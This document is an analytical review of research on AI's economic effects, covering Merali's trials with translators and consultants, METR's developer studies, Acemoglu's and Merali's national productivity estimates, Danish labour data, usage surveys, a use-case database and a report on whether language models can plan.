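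When Merali registered *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) in May 2025, he named the effect of training compute as the main analysis. That effect was indistinguishable from zero, and the paper leads with release date instead. He also planned to test 16 models with 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, who do not appear in the results. The final sample of more than 500 people is better than the planned 250, but because of these changes, someone should replicate the 8% finding before others rely on it. Merali has already used it, with the 81%, to estimate AI's effect on US productivity.

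### Tasks that need tools

The models helped far less on agentic tasks. Total earnings per minute rose by $1.58 on analysis and writing tasks but by $0.34 on agentic ones, and the second gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains is barely statistically significant.

Merali also reports that newer models cut the time spent on analysis and writing tasks by 10.7% a year, compared with 4.8% for agentic tasks. This difference is much less reliable, because it nearly disappears when he adds controls for people's background and abilities, with the rates becoming about 10.5% and 9.6%.

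Participants exchanged text with the model in a chat window. The model could not open the spreadsheet or send the email, so workers had to do those steps by hand, however strong the model was. The results on agentic tasks are therefore not evidence about agents. Merali acknowledges that the design may underestimate what AI could do, particularly on these tasks.

### Better models without better work

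The two trials differ most on quality. The figures in the table are adjusted for the task and for language or profession.

| | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts and managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time saved with any model | 31% | 9%, could be chance |
| Time saved per tenfold rise in compute | 12.3% (9% on a logarithmic scale) | 5.9%, could be chance |
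| Gain in grade with any model, out of 7 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Gain in grade per tenfold rise in compute | 0.25 | −0.03 on analysis and writing, could be chance |

Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and the same kind of expert graders scored their answers. The models' grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute. The weakest scored between 3.3 and 3.7, about the same as people working alone, who averaged 3.5, and the best scored above 6. People who worked with a model averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used, which was higher than people or the weakest models scored alone but much lower than the strongest scored alone.

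Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the upper end of the confidence interval for people working with models is a rise of 0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute, about half the estimated rise for models alone.

Merali thinks people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they could write themselves, and that their edits bring a better draft down towards their own level. The averages fit this, but they also fit other explanations, such as people doing just enough to earn the bonus, since a grade of 6 or 7 earned no more than a 5. That could explain an average of 5, but the actual average was below the grade needed for the bonus. People with the best models could have saved time and usually doubled their pay by handing in the model's answer unchanged, so either they did not realise how good it was or they never saw it.

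The second possibility deserves more attention than Merali gives it. For the model-only grades, each model answered the whole task at once. A worker might instead have asked for help with one paragraph, or pasted in half of the instructions, and received an answer that would have graded well below 6. Participants rated how much they used the model at only 3.6 out of 5. If this is what happened, they never had excellent drafts to spoil. Merali's paper compares only the averages, but his website let him monitor how people used the models, so it may be possible to compare what each person received with what that person handed in.

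The graders' tastes may also have affected the scores. In the consulting trial, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that answers written with GPT-4 scored higher for coherence even though fewer of them were correct. If Merali's graders liked a model's smooth prose, a worker who rewrote it could lose marks without making the content worse.

People given weak models may have secretly used a better chatbot, which would raise their grades towards everyone else's. People given no model could have done the same, but most probably didn't, given their average grade of 3.5.

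Whatever the cause, it did not have the same effect in the translation trial, where grades rose with compute even though people produced the final text. Perhaps translators could check a draft against the original line by line and leave good sentences alone, whereas it is harder to tell whether a business memo is already excellent. Merali did not grade translations by models alone, so it is unknown whether the translators passed on all of the models' improvement or only some.

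Merali also writes that quality stayed flat across generations of models, which goes further than his evidence. He tested whether quality stayed flat as compute increased. His regression on release date shows grades on analysis and writing rising by nearly 0.4 points a year, but it again counts people without a model as month zero, so the rise may come mostly from having a model at all. To settle the point, he would need to run the release-date regression only on people with models.

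### How far the results reach

In both trials, people did short tasks for companies and readers they knew nothing about. A consulting project can last weeks and depend on what the team has learned about the client. Merali notes that his tasks were much shorter than the projects common in companies.

The recruits came from websites, and Merali relied partly on what they reported about their pay and skills. The recruits may not represent the best people in their fields, which could inflate the measured gains because weaker workers tended to benefit more. Slower translators saved more time than faster ones. In the consulting trial, the half with lower starting scores improved more on the shoe tasks, although the other half improved too.

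Randomly assigning people to models also can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of other differences between the models. A model with ten times the compute is usually also newer, and developers have usually put more work into making it helpful in conversation. Release date reflects even more of these differences. It is useful for forecasting how much next year's models will help, provided that progress continues in the same way, but less useful for predicting what would happen if companies stopped building larger models.

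Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. The interviewees described similar problems, including models that change during a study, comparison groups that are hard to keep away from AI, and participants whose skill with AI keeps growing. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants, so Merali's were large by comparison. He also provided the models through his own website, which gave him more control over what people used than if they had chosen their own chatbots. But his participants used AI with the skills people had in 2024 and 2025, and the same model might help a more practised user more.

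### Experienced software developers

METR tested AI with people who knew their work far better than Merali's recruits knew theirs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and each task was randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

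The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In GitHub's trial, participants estimated a 35% gain in productivity when Copilot had cut the time by 56%.

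In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they said it lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. Becker and colleagues caution that these explanations for the slowdown are tentative because they had too little data to test each one separately.

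They also criticised the task in GitHub's trial. Writing a basic web server is unlike most programming work, and a model has probably seen many similar programs in training. Merali's analysis and writing tasks partly share this weakness because they are self-contained. METR's trial was more realistic, since its 16 developers worked on their own projects, but few other workers are in that situation. METR's slowdown and Merali's gains can both be right, because AI helps people less when they already know exactly what to do.

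As models improved, METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new ones, so both include no effect. A change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving in less than a year would be far faster than Merali's 8% a year, but the 18% estimate comes from ten developers.

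METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Time also became hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

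In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the independent analyst TFD (2026) found a 6% time saving across METR's data and a 12% saving on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's suspicion, since developers were holding back tasks of this kind.

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they again rely on impressions that may be mistaken. METR (2026) published a survey in May in which the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For March 2025, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI at about that time. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers'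 impressions had been.

None of these trials measures all the work that AI creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were getting more done, but the time spent reviewing their code and the number of bugs had grown several times faster than their output. Merali's measurements stop when a worker hands in a task, so they would miss extra work of this kind.

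METR is considering several changes to its design, including running shorter experiments with higher pay and assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole experiment. Another option is to give everyone the same tasks, as GitHub and Merali did. This would prevent developers from holding back the work on which AI helps most, but it would be less realistic than letting them work on their own projects.

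## From trial results to estimates of national productivity

Merali used each trial to estimate how much AI could raise US productivity over ten years. He estimated 6.9% from the trial with translators and about 20% from the one with consultants, data analysts and managers. The best-known sceptical estimate, made with the same short formula, is at most 0.71%. Merali's 6.9% is higher partly because he used better models, but mostly because he left out one of the formula's four numbers. For the 20% estimate, he also used an output gain where the formula requires a cost saving.

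### Hulten's theorem and the sceptical estimate

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose accounting makes up 10% of the economy and new software makes it 20% cheaper. The country can then produce everything it did before with about 2% less labour and equipment, because 20% of 10% is 2%. In general, the gain in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, is roughly the share of activity affected times the saving on it. The rule holds for small changes, but a very large saving would change how much accounting people buy, and therefore accounting's share of the economy.

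Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied four numbers:

- AI could help with 19.9% of the tasks in the economy.
- Using AI will be profitable within ten years for 23% of those tasks.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of 14% from a study of call-centre staff and 40% from an experiment on professional writing.
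- Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the tasks, and capital for the rest.

The product is 0.70%. The April 2024 abstract, as quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024), gives a maximum of 0.71% over ten years. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. Harder tasks depend more on context and often have no objective measure of success for an AI system to learn from.

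### How Merali reached 6.9%

Merali kept the 19.9% and the 57% but argued that the 27% came from outdated models. By his estimate, the call-centre model took about 10^23 calculations to train and the model in the writing experiment about 10^24, while the largest models in his own trial took about 10^25. He used the translators' results to adjust for the difference:

- For translators, a model the size of the call-centre one would give 54.9% of the benefit of the largest model in the trial. Dividing 14% by 0.549 gives 25.5%, his estimate of what the call-centre study would have found with the best model of 2024.
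- A model the size of the one in the writing experiment would give 72.8% of the benefit. Dividing 40% by 0.728 gives 54.9%.
- He then extended the line to models trained with 10^30 calculations, which he expected by 2030. The two figures rose to 39.1% and 84.4%.

Merali gives the average of the last two as 61.2%. The correct average is 61.75%, but the difference hardly affects the result. He multiplies 0.199 × 0.57 × 0.612 to get his estimate of 6.9%.

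This calculation leaves out the 23% for profitable tasks because Merali set that share to 100%. Acemoglu had taken the 23% from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to buy cameras and other equipment. Language models are much cheaper to use. The computing for nearly 1,400 AI-assisted translations in Merali's trial cost less than a dollar, and the price of a given level of performance had been falling about tenfold a year. Merali therefore concluded that if a language model can help with a task, using it will be profitable.

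Merali's estimate is 9.9 times Acemoglu's. Dropping the 23% multiplies the result by 4.3, while raising the saving from 27% to 61.2% multiplies it by only 2.3. If he had kept the 23%, the larger saving from better models would have raised the estimate from 0.7% to 1.6%.

Merali is right that a figure for computer vision is a poor guide to language models, but 100% is also hard to believe. Besides paying to run a model, a company has to connect it to its systems, train staff, write rules for its use and check the results. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework and estimates that AI could affect 40% of labour income, about twice Acemoglu's share, but still assumes that only some of this would be feasible and profitable to automate.

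### How the estimate rose to 20%

For the later estimate, Merali started from his own finding that people with a model earned 81.3% more per minute, before bonuses. He assumed that each further year of progress would cut the time per task by 8%, as it had in the trial. After five years, a task would take 0.92^5, or 66%, of the time it takes with today's models. Output per minute would be 1.813 ÷ 0.659, or 2.75 times that of a person without AI, a gain of 175.1%. Multiplying this gain by 19.9% and 57% gives 19.9%. Merali again leaves out the 23%, and this time he attributes the higher result only to a higher starting point and continued progress.

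Merali stopped at five years because the midpoint of the decade might represent the average. But Acemoglu's 0.71% is the total gain after ten years, so the comparable figure is the one for year ten, which would be 36% by Merali's method.

However, the 175.1% should not be in the formula, because it measures extra output per minute and the formula uses savings in cost. The two are nearly the same for small changes, since producing 10% more per minute means that each unit takes 9% less time, but they differ greatly for large ones. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per minute needs 36% of the time for each unit, a saving of 64%. A saving cannot exceed 100%, so even if AI removed all the labour from every task it could help with, the formula would give only 19.9% × 57%, or 11.3%. With the 64% saving, it gives 7.2%.

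Output would rise by 20% if people spent as long on these tasks as before, produced 2.75 times as much, and sold it all at the old price. But a consultancy that writes nearly three times as many reports will probably not find clients who value the extra ones as highly. A more moderate assumption is that prices fall and people buy more, so these tasks keep the same share of total spending. The gain is then 2.75^0.113 − 1, or about 12%. Merali assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed, which fits the 7.2% best.

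The starting figure of 81.3% is also too high, since people with a model saved at most 9% of their time. Applying five years of progress to 9% gives a time saving of 40% and a national productivity gain of 4.5%, though this estimate leaves out the improvement in quality.

The table shows how much depends on each choice.

| Figure used for the saving on each task | Result if every task AI can help with is profitable | Result if 23% are |
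|---|---:|---:|
| 27%, as in Acemoglu | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 61.2%, Merali's figure from the translators | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| 175.1%, Merali's later figure, a gain in output | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| 64%, the same gain expressed as a saving | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| 40%, starting from a 9% saving in time | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 100%, no labour needed at all | 11.3% | 2.6% |

The 6.9% estimate may have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the 61.2% is also a gain in output, the saving is 38% and the estimate falls to 4.3%.

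### Assumptions behind both estimates

Merali reached 6.9% by assuming that the ratio between the gains from large and small models is the same in other kinds of work as in translation, even if the gains themselves differ. His later trial casts doubt on this, because extra training compute saved consultants, analysts and managers only about half as much time as it saved translators.

Merali also extrapolated his line from a roughly hundredfold range of compute over a further 100,000-fold increase. The forecast he cites in his closing discussion is for 10,000-fold growth in six years, which would reach only about 10^29 calculations by 2030. The 20% estimate doesn't depend on a figure for future compute, but it assumes five more years of progress at a rate he measured with little precision. However, the 81.3% is an average over old and new models, so the best current ones may already help more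 than that.

Both estimates apply the savings from short tasks to all the work that AI can help with. A consultant who drafts a memo in half the time may still wait a week for the client to answer it. However, newer agents can do much more of a long project than the chatbots in the trials could.

Merali's main reply to such doubts is that the framework leaves out several ways AI could raise growth. It doesn't account for new kinds of work or faster scientific progress, although AI has already helped scientists predict protein structures. He therefore suggests that his estimates may be lower bounds. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an independent critique, similarly argues that Acemoglu set out to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but left out the most important ones.

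This is a strong objection to treating 0.71% as a forecast of everything AI will do. If AI speeds up research, the gains could build on one another for years, and a formula that multiplies today's tasks by a saving cannot capture that. But the objection doesn't justify the 20% estimate, because that figure is supposed to follow from the framework without any of these effects. It also doesn't make either estimate a lower bound, because the effects Merali did include could be smaller than he assumed.

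### What has happened to pay and hours

The most detailed evidence on chatbots' effects outside experiments comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 occupations where they expected chatbots to have the earliest and strongest effects, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The researchers could then compare changes in pay and hours since ChatGPT's launch between chatbot users and similar non-users.

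They found no effect on either, and their estimates ruled out an average effect above 2%. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), had ruled out anything above 1%, as FlowingData (2025) reported. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large benefits, and no occupation showed a significant effect.

Workers can use chatbots widely and save time without their hours or pay changing. About 43% of employers encouraged workers to use chatbots. Where employers also provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used one and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85% of users put time they saved into other tasks at work, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Someone who moves on to other tasks works the same hours and, unless the employer offers a raise, earns the same pay.

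Humlum and Vestergaard's study is weak evidence about productivity. If chatbots let people do 10% more work in the same hours for the same pay, employers would benefit but the Danish records would show no change. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check for this because their data on company revenue stopped in 2022. Their method also misses any effect that users and non-users share, such as lower pay across a whole occupation. The records stop at the end of 2024, so they mostly describe people using chatbots rather than today's agents.

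The study is more informative about jobs. In the United States, other researchers had found a sharp fall since 2022 in the employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but companies that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for it. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at similar rates to other workplaces. People who used chatbots were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

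### Productivity and employment in 2026

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the previous three years. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

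If productivity kept rising at the rate the executives expected, it would be 4.7% higher after ten years, much closer to Merali's 6.9% than to Acemoglu's 0.71%. But that rate is based on their guesses about their own companies, and more than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly but for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

National statistics are harder to interpret. US output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing. A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. In Britain, output per hour rose 2.5% over the same year, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q3 2026*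 (2026). That was slower than the 4.1% rise the year before, although AI had improved in the meantime.

Spread evenly over ten years, Acemoglu's 0.71% adds 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, Merali's 6.9% adds 0.67 and his 20% adds 1.8. An effect of 0.07 points would be impossible to detect in figures that vary this much, and one of 0.67 would be hard to separate from everything else that affects productivity. If AI were already adding 1.8 points in the United States, all other causes together would have added only about 0.3 points in the latest year. That seems unlikely, but the effect could still be large later in the decade. The comparison is also loose, because output per hour includes gains from companies buying more equipment, which the formula is meant to exclude.

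The economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed the strong US productivity figures to growing output and slow growth in hours worked. None of them mentioned AI. Hiring was weak, but layoffs were also low. Hiring would be weak if companies used AI instead of taking on new staff, but it is also often weak when employers are cautious, and national totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

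### Why large savings on tasks can have small effects

By the same formula, a large saving on individual tasks can produce a small gain in national productivity. In the translation trial, people with a model took 31% less time. If AI saved that much on all the work it can help with, the national gain would be 3.5% (31% × 19.9% × 57%). If people used AI for only a quarter of that work, the gain would be 0.9%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

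Some of the time saved also goes to work that AI creates. At Danish workplaces with chatbot initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology. Across all workplaces, 35% of new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into existing work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported new work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

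Productivity also depends on how people use the time they save. An hour moved from writing routine letters to winning new customers may be worth more than the letters were, while an hour spent polishing a report that was already good enough adds almost nothing. Some benefits don't appear in the statistics, such as better lessons at a school that charges no fees.

Companies may need years to reorganise around a new technology. They pay for training and new procedures at the start, so measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may be at a similar stage. If so, companies that adopted AI early should later become more productive than similar companies that did not. Researchers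 could check this by linking surveys like the Danish one to newer company accounts.

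## Surveys, collected use cases and a report on planning

Merali gave people a model and measured its effect on their work. Four other grants funded research on what people were already doing with language models or what the models could do, and all four led to published work. Rethink Priorities interviewed and surveyed users, Carnegie Mellon and UC Santa Barbara jointly collected 94,000 use cases, and Jennifer Lin wrote a report on planning.

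### Nineteen heavy users

Rethink Priorities published its findings in 2025 as three reports by Jamie Elsey, Willem Sleegers and David Moss. For the first, *LLM use in the workplace*, they interviewed 19 self-described power users between April and July 2024. Most came from online tech forums and a data-science meetup in the Netherlands. Twelve worked in data science or engineering or as technology consultants, and all 19 used a language model daily or almost daily.

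The researchers sorted what these people did into eight groups: searching, summarising, explaining, writing, answering customers, coding, generating ideas, and analysing text. Most of the uses were ordinary, but a few people had built elaborate systems. One developer's system was for an insurance company that received very large numbers of calls after severe weather. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed each call as the customer spoke, and GPT searched the company's policies for the relevant clauses and showed them to the employee on the phone.

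Some interviewees said the models failed at least half the time, but they didn't much mind because they could quickly tell when an answer was useless. Almost nobody checked the answers systematically. One person, who had been moved into a cybersecurity job after losing another role, relied almost entirely on a model both to propose security checks and to validate them. In a survey, he might simply have rated the model very useful.

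The researchers turned away volunteers whose uses seemed generic or whose jobs they had already covered. This made the interviews more varied than ordinary use. They therefore can't show how common anything is, and Rethink Priorities did not use them for that. The interviews mainly helped the researchers decide what to ask in the surveys. For example, the drawbacks interviewees mentioned became the survey's list of barriers to use.

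For Anthropic's later *What 81,000 people*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 people in 159 countries. That many interviews will turn up rarer uses and worries than 19 can, but people willing to be interviewed by an AI probably like AI more than most people do.

### What weighting adds to an informal poll

An informal poll includes whoever chooses to answer. If keen users are more likely to respond, the result will be too high, and collecting more answers in the same way won't fix it. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted random sampling, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of being picked. Researchers can then calculate how far chance is likely to have moved the result, although refusals can still distort it.

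Weighting corrects an unrepresentative sample after the data have been collected. Suppose graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population. In the sample, 60% of graduates and 30% of the others have used a language model, so the raw result is 45%. Weighting each group by its share of the population lowers the result to 40%.

Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,370 American adults online in November 2024 for *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*. It used a more elaborate version of this method, multilevel regression and poststratification. The researchers modelled how the answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, place and political party. They then predicted the answer for each combination of these characteristics and weighted it by the number of people in the country with that combination. They estimated that 47% of adults had ever used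 a language model and 40% had used ChatGPT.

The survey was much better than an informal poll, but it was not the random sample that Open Philanthropy wanted. The respondents came from online panels, and weighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers measure. An earlier sample had been badly biased because Reddit users are especially likely to have tried language models, so this time the researchers also balanced recruitment by social media use. As a check, they estimated presidential approval with the same method and got a result close to those of other polls. This suggests that the sample had a representative mix of political views, but it could still have included too many people who like new technology.

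Other surveys give conflicting evidence on whether 47% was too high. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a share of about a third in 2024 and about half in February 2026. But the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University, using a randomly recruited panel, had already found that half of adults used language models in January 2025. The true figure for late 2024 was probably between a third and a half.

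"Ever used" also includes people who tried ChatGPT once. Rethink Priorities estimated that 56% of adults used no language model in a typical week and another 15% used one for less than an hour, leaving 29% who used one for an hour or more. By February 2026, 24% used a chatbot every day, though 51% still did not use one at all, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work, according to Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026).

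The most common uses in Rethink Priorities' survey were searching (61% of users), getting explanations (42%) and writing (40%). Eleven percent said they used language models to automate tasks, but many of them described something much simpler, including one person who had asked Siri to turn on the lights.

People who used the models for work or study also estimated the effect on their productivity. The researchers split them into two groups and asked one how productive they were compared with before they had language models, and the other how productive they would be without them. The first group reported an average gain of 3%, which could be chance. In that group, 5 of 175 people said their productivity had doubled, while 35 of 173 in the second group said theirs would halve if they lost access. Someone whose output would halve without a model should be producing twice as much with it, so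 the two answers should be about equally common. Many people probably have no clear idea how much the models help them, and the wording of the question influences their answers. A less likely explanation is that some people had come to depend on the models and would now struggle more without them than they had before.

### Software workers

Between January and March 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 Americans with programming backgrounds for the third report, *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers*. It recruited them from two websites for research participants by filtering for technical skills, so the results may not represent all American programmers. Its figure for ChatGPT use, 82%, matched the one in a large 2024 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow. But participants chose to take part in both surveys, so both figures could be too high for the same reason.

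91% had used a language model for work, but most were light users. Half used one for no more than two hours a week, and another 11% generally did not use one for work. They were also more wary than adults in general, with 57% naming accuracy as a barrier, compared with 23%. This may be because they used the models for work where mistakes are easier to notice.

On average, respondents said language models made them 22% more productive. Those who rated themselves advanced or expert users reported a gain of 34%, and the others 14%. People who used the models for coding reported saving about three hours a week on it, a large saving given that most of the sample used the models for at most two hours a week. The coders may have been heavier users, or a few very large answers may have raised the average. Rethink Priorities warned that these impressions could be wrong, citing the METR trial in which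 developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Sorting 94,000 use cases

Carnegie Mellon and UC Santa Barbara had promised a database and taxonomy of use cases, and they delivered both. Cheng, Ghate and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, collected 15,000 Reddit posts and 79,000 news articles from June 2020 to December 2024 and put them on a public dashboard. A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories with definitions, so that two people sorting the same post should usually put it in the same place. The researchers built theirs in several steps:

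- They searched Reddit and the news for the names of language models and removed duplicates.
- Two people labelled 2,000 of the results by hand as describing a use or not. Only about 15% did. The researchers used these labels to train a small language model to filter the rest.
- They adapted an existing list of 14 uses, based on what the user wants to achieve, such as creating content, making a decision or finding information. For occupations they used the broad groups in O*NET, a database of American jobs, because most posts said too little for anything finer.
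- GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarised each case and assigned it to one or more uses and occupations. It reconsidered labels it was unsure of.
- The researchers compared its labels with human ones on 1,000 cases.

GPT-4o-mini's labels were decent but far from perfect. It was right about 68% of the cases it labelled as process automation, and it missed 38% of the cases that involved managers. Errors of this size matter little to someone looking for examples of how managers use AI, but they could easily change a ranking of occupations.

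Creating and synthesising content were the most common uses in the database, whereas search was by far the most common use among the public. This is because Reddit users and journalists write about uses that are new, impressive or alarming, and rarely about looking something up. The number of cases rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, partly because people wrote much more about AI after ChatGPT's launch.

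Cheng and colleagues also counted announcements and advertisements for products that might have had no users yet, so many of the cases are not reports of someone using a model. News articles make up 84% of the database, so companies' hopes for their products may heavily influence the totals.

The researchers tried to correct for some occupations getting more attention than others. They divided the number of language-model cases in each occupation by that occupation's share of all posts and articles. Suppose there are 2,000 cases about managers and 1,000 about teachers, but managers feature in 20% of all posts and articles and teachers in 5%. The results are 10,000 for managers and 20,000 for teachers, so AI is twice as prominent in writing about teachers. After this correction, business, management and computing fell, while education, healthcare, and the arts and media stayed high.

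The correction is sensible, but the result still measures how much people write about AI in each field. Education also includes students, so its high rate may reflect homework as much as teaching. The researchers estimated each occupation's share from samples of 1,000 items, which makes the rate imprecise for occupations that rarely appear.

The taxonomy records who used a model and what for, but not whether it worked, which is mainly what Open Philanthropy wanted to learn. The posts often contain this information. In one, a teacher describes students passing AI-written text through several models to make it look human. Adding a label for success to the existing database would probably be more useful than collecting another 94,000 cases.

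### Whether language models can plan

Lin, who had worked in theoretical physics and at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a report of about 40 pages and summarised it in *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?*. A system that does model-based planning predicts the results of possible moves and compares them before acting. To build a tower from a pile of blocks, for example, it would work out several steps ahead which blocks each move would free or bury. Another system might make the same moves because it had seen similar puzzles, without predicting anything.

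Lin chose the question because people often bring it up when they argue about whether language models will lead to human-level AI, while meaning different things by a "world model". She thought this kind of planning might be necessary for some consequential tasks. She mostly relied on results from existing benchmarks instead of running new tests, and concluded that models up to GPT-4 probably could not plan more than trivially far ahead, even in very simple worlds. She thought the same was probably true of reasoning models up to o1 in relatively simple worlds. (A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.)

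*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on puzzles such as rearranging blocks, and GPT-4 produced a working plan only about 12% of the time.

Models have improved a lot since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including puzzles and deliveries, and checked every plan with a program. Some of the block puzzles had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the usual benchmark. The models could not use tools. The researchers also replaced every meaningful name with random letters, so that a model could not rely on knowing what a truck or a block is.

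| | Tasks solved with normal names | With scrambled names |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 hard block puzzles in one set, while two conventional planners solved 22 and 13 within five minutes each.

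Lin's verdict on GPT-4 and o1 may still be right, but it is not a good guide to current models. It is less clear whether these models do what she meant by model-based planning, since she had warned that benchmarks might measure it imperfectly. In block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, a well-known method that involves little comparison of alternatives. It also did especially well on tasks where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it solved 15 of 45 tasks, while the planner solved 22.

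In its written reasoning, Gemini also often identified four of the eight kinds of task despite the scrambled names, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles from its training. But on the four kinds it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before, out of 141, which memory of particular puzzles can't explain.

Lin's prediction that larger systems might manage model-based planning inefficiently has held up better than her verdict. Her reason was that they might have to write each intermediate situation into their chain of thought. Gemini sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of text) on a single puzzle, while the conventional planners usually needed seconds on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy for the same job.

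Planning ability also varies between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reported that, without an added planning system, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on the usual benchmark, while GPT-5.4 did much worse. Schepanowski and Ling tested models on a sliding-tile puzzle in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) and argued that models without tools still have limited planning ability.

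Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of planning. *Axes of planning in LLMs* describes Anthropic's finding that Claude selected a rhyming word before writing the line of verse leading up to it. This shows that the model can aim for something several words ahead, though that is much simpler than comparing the consequences of different actions.

### What companies can see

AI companies can study how people use their models by analysing conversations, without relying on users' memories. Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer the same questions about each conversation in an anonymised sample. The questions covered how hard the task was, what skills it involved, how much Claude did on its own, whether it succeeded, and whether the task was for work, study or personal use.

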